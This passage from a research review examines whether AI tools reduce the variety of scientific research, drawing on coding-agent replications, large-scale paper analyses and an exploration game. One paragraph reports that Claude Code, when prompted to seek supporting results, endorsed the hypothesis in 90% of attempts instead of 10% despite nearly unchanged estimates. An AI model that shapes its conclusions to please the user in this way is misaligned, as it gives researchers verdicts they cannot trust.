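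The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which AI fills the gaps between things people already know. In these models, moderately capable AI makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists do more incremental research. They move into new areas only when AI is very capable. If that is right, studies of older tools could be a poor guide to the effects of current ones.

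### Evidence that research has stayed varied

#### Coding agents and methods

Researchers who ask the same question can still answer it in different ways. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents all choose the same method. They reused a task from an earlier project, in which 73 human teams had analysed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each did the task 20 times, with no memory of earlier attempts.

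| | Average number of statistical models per attempt | Clear evidence that immigration reduces support | Clear evidence that it increases support | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of the human teams | 15.9 | 22.1% | 19.4% | 58.5% |
| Codex | 17.9 | 23.4% | 15.8% | 60.8% |
| Claude Code | 52.9 | 19.3% | 3.8% | 76.8% |

The last three columns give the share of statistical models with each result, weighting each team or attempt equally. Codex was about as varied in its methods as the human teams, and Claude Code ran about three times as many models. Neither agent built exactly the same model as any human team. So twenty laboratories using one of these agents would not all get the same analysis.

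However, running more models did not produce a wider range of answers. Claude Code was much less likely than the human teams to find clear evidence that immigration increases support. Codex used the same basic type of regression in 95% of its attempts.

The agents' conclusions were also easy to influence. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but it concluded that the hypothesis was right in 90% of attempts, up from 10%. A scientist who lets an advisor know which answer she wants could get a similarly unreliable verdict on her project, even if the estimates behind it are sound.

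The study weakens the claim that AI always reduces variety. But because the question and data were fixed in advance, it can't show whether the agents would have chosen different questions. Tang and Yang found the least originality in the choice of questions.

#### Long-standing trends in 2.5 million papers

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) present the broadest contrary evidence in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. For each year, they measured how much the technical terms in randomly chosen pairs of papers overlapped, on a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. They checked whether the trend changed after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

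In mathematics and physics, the variety of topics hardly changed. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before 2022, as the field concentrated on deep learning, and this trend slowed slightly afterwards. Anyone who compared papers from before and after ChatGPT without accounting for the earlier trend could easily have attributed the whole decline in variety to AI.

In health and life sciences, the decline sped up after 2022, as people worried about AI would expect, but much of it came from standard passages about licences, data access and ethical approval, which journals increasingly require. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 common phrases of this kind, most of the decline disappeared. After the removal, the evidence in health sciences still favoured a faster decline by about 7 to 1, but only because of the 2025 figures.

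The wording of papers did change after 2022. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became much more frequent, including "underscore" and "emphasize", and 199 plainer words, such as "good" and "happen", became rarer. So AI seems to have clearly influenced how scientists write before it detectably influenced what they write about.

This study is the best check on whether all the possible effects of AI have added up to a large change, and so far they have not. But it could easily miss a small change. Suppose a fifth of the papers in a field came from AI-assisted ideas, and these were 7.5% closer to one another than other papers were, the gap that Tang and Yang found. Only 4% of pairs would contain two such papers (0.2²), so the average distance would fall by 0.3%. Bekkerman and colleagues could not rule out an extra decline of about 0.45% in the life sciences by 2025. If half the papers came from AI-assisted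 ideas, the average distance would fall by about 1.9%, which would be much harder to miss. This comparison is rough because the two studies measure distance differently.

Timing is another reason for caution. The data cover three years after ChatGPT's release, and a biology paper from 2025 may describe a project its researchers chose in 2021. Bao and colleagues used a different method on 39 million papers and reported that the spread of research had narrowed.

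### Whether AI-given odds change what scientists choose

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that measures how odds from an AI system change which projects scientists choose. The studies above bear on advice only indirectly:

| Study | What it tests | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and Yang | Whether AI proposes similar ideas | No scientist chose among the ideas |
| Qian and colleagues | Whether AI-assisted proposals are more alike, and how human reviewers treat them | Signs of AI writing do not reveal whether AI helped choose the project |
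| Alizadeh and colleagues | Whether AI proposes similar methods | The question was already chosen |
| Hao and colleagues | Whether AI draws people to questions that suit its tools | Most of the tools analysed data and gave no advice |
| Hill and Stein; Sun and colleagues | Whether AI draws people to questions that suit its tools | AlphaFold2 predicts structures, not a project's chance of success |
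| Bekkerman and colleagues | All the effects together | Papers with and without AI help are mixed together |

A scientist could ask a chatbot how likely each of five projects is to succeed, drop four of them, and write the proposal for the fifth herself. Qian and colleagues' method would detect no AI in her abstract, even though the chatbot's estimates had determined which project she chose.

Scientists would probably respond to odds they believed, since probability mattered most to the scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed. If judging an idea less probable makes scientists less willing to pursue it, an advisor that lowered a scientist's probability rating by three points on the nine-point scale would lower her willingness by about 0.9 points. But the surveyed scientists judged the probabilities themselves, and they might give less weight to a number from an AI system.

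Two studies come closer to testing advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that began with 34,340 manuscripts and sent AI feedback to authors. It was designed to measure whether they revised their papers and took up new tools. They had already chosen and done the research when the feedback arrived. *Exploit or Explore?* follows laboratories over sixteen years as they used an AI-assisted analysis of their past results to choose which protein structures to work on. These were real choices between projects, but the records don't show what the laboratories would have chosen without the analysis.

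#### When accurate information makes a group worse off

An experiment outside science suggests how accurate odds could narrow the range of research in a field. Clancy's *prediction technologies and innovation* describes a game in which people choose among options with unknown payouts, then choose again after the group has learned from the first round. If players know in advance where to find a middling payout, many take it. Fewer people explore, the group is less likely to find the best option, and participants usually end up worse off than if they had known nothing in advance.

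An invented version with five people and five boxes shows why. One box is worth 10, one is worth 5 and three are worth nothing. After the first round everyone sees what the others found, and in the second round they can all choose the same box. If they know nothing at the start and choose at random, each person earns 3 on average in the first round, and there is a 67% chance that somebody finds the 10. If they then take the best box found so far, or guess again if every box they opened was empty, each person averages about 8.5 in the second round, for a total of 11.5.

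Now suppose that an advisor truthfully tells everyone which box contains the 5. Each other box is worth 2.5 on average, so everyone takes the 5 in both rounds and earns 10. One person could help the group by opening another box, but she would expect to earn only 8.75 herself. Everyone is worse off on average than they would be without the advisor, even though the information was accurate and useful to each person.

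The biologist's safe project is like the box worth 5. The comparison isn't exact, because scientists know more about their options than the players do, can't instantly switch to a colleague's discovery, and may get credit for discovering something first. The experiment is a good reason to test advice on groups of scientists, but it doesn't show that AI advisors have already had this effect.

#### What a direct test would need

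Researchers could test this directly by asking scientists to list a safe project and a long shot that they are seriously considering, then randomly assigning them to receive no advice, only the odds, or the odds together with the payoff needed to make the long shot worthwhile. If 30% of scientists would choose the long shot without advice, and the odds alone reduced that to 20%, the study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many is realistic, since more than 5,000 scientists gave Bao and colleagues usable ratings.

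The researchers would also have to compare the chosen projects with one another, because two groups could pick equally many long shots and still differ in variety. Everyone in one group might have picked the same long shot, for example. The researchers would also need to check what the scientists were working on a year or two later, since people can easily say they will pursue a long shot and then not do it.
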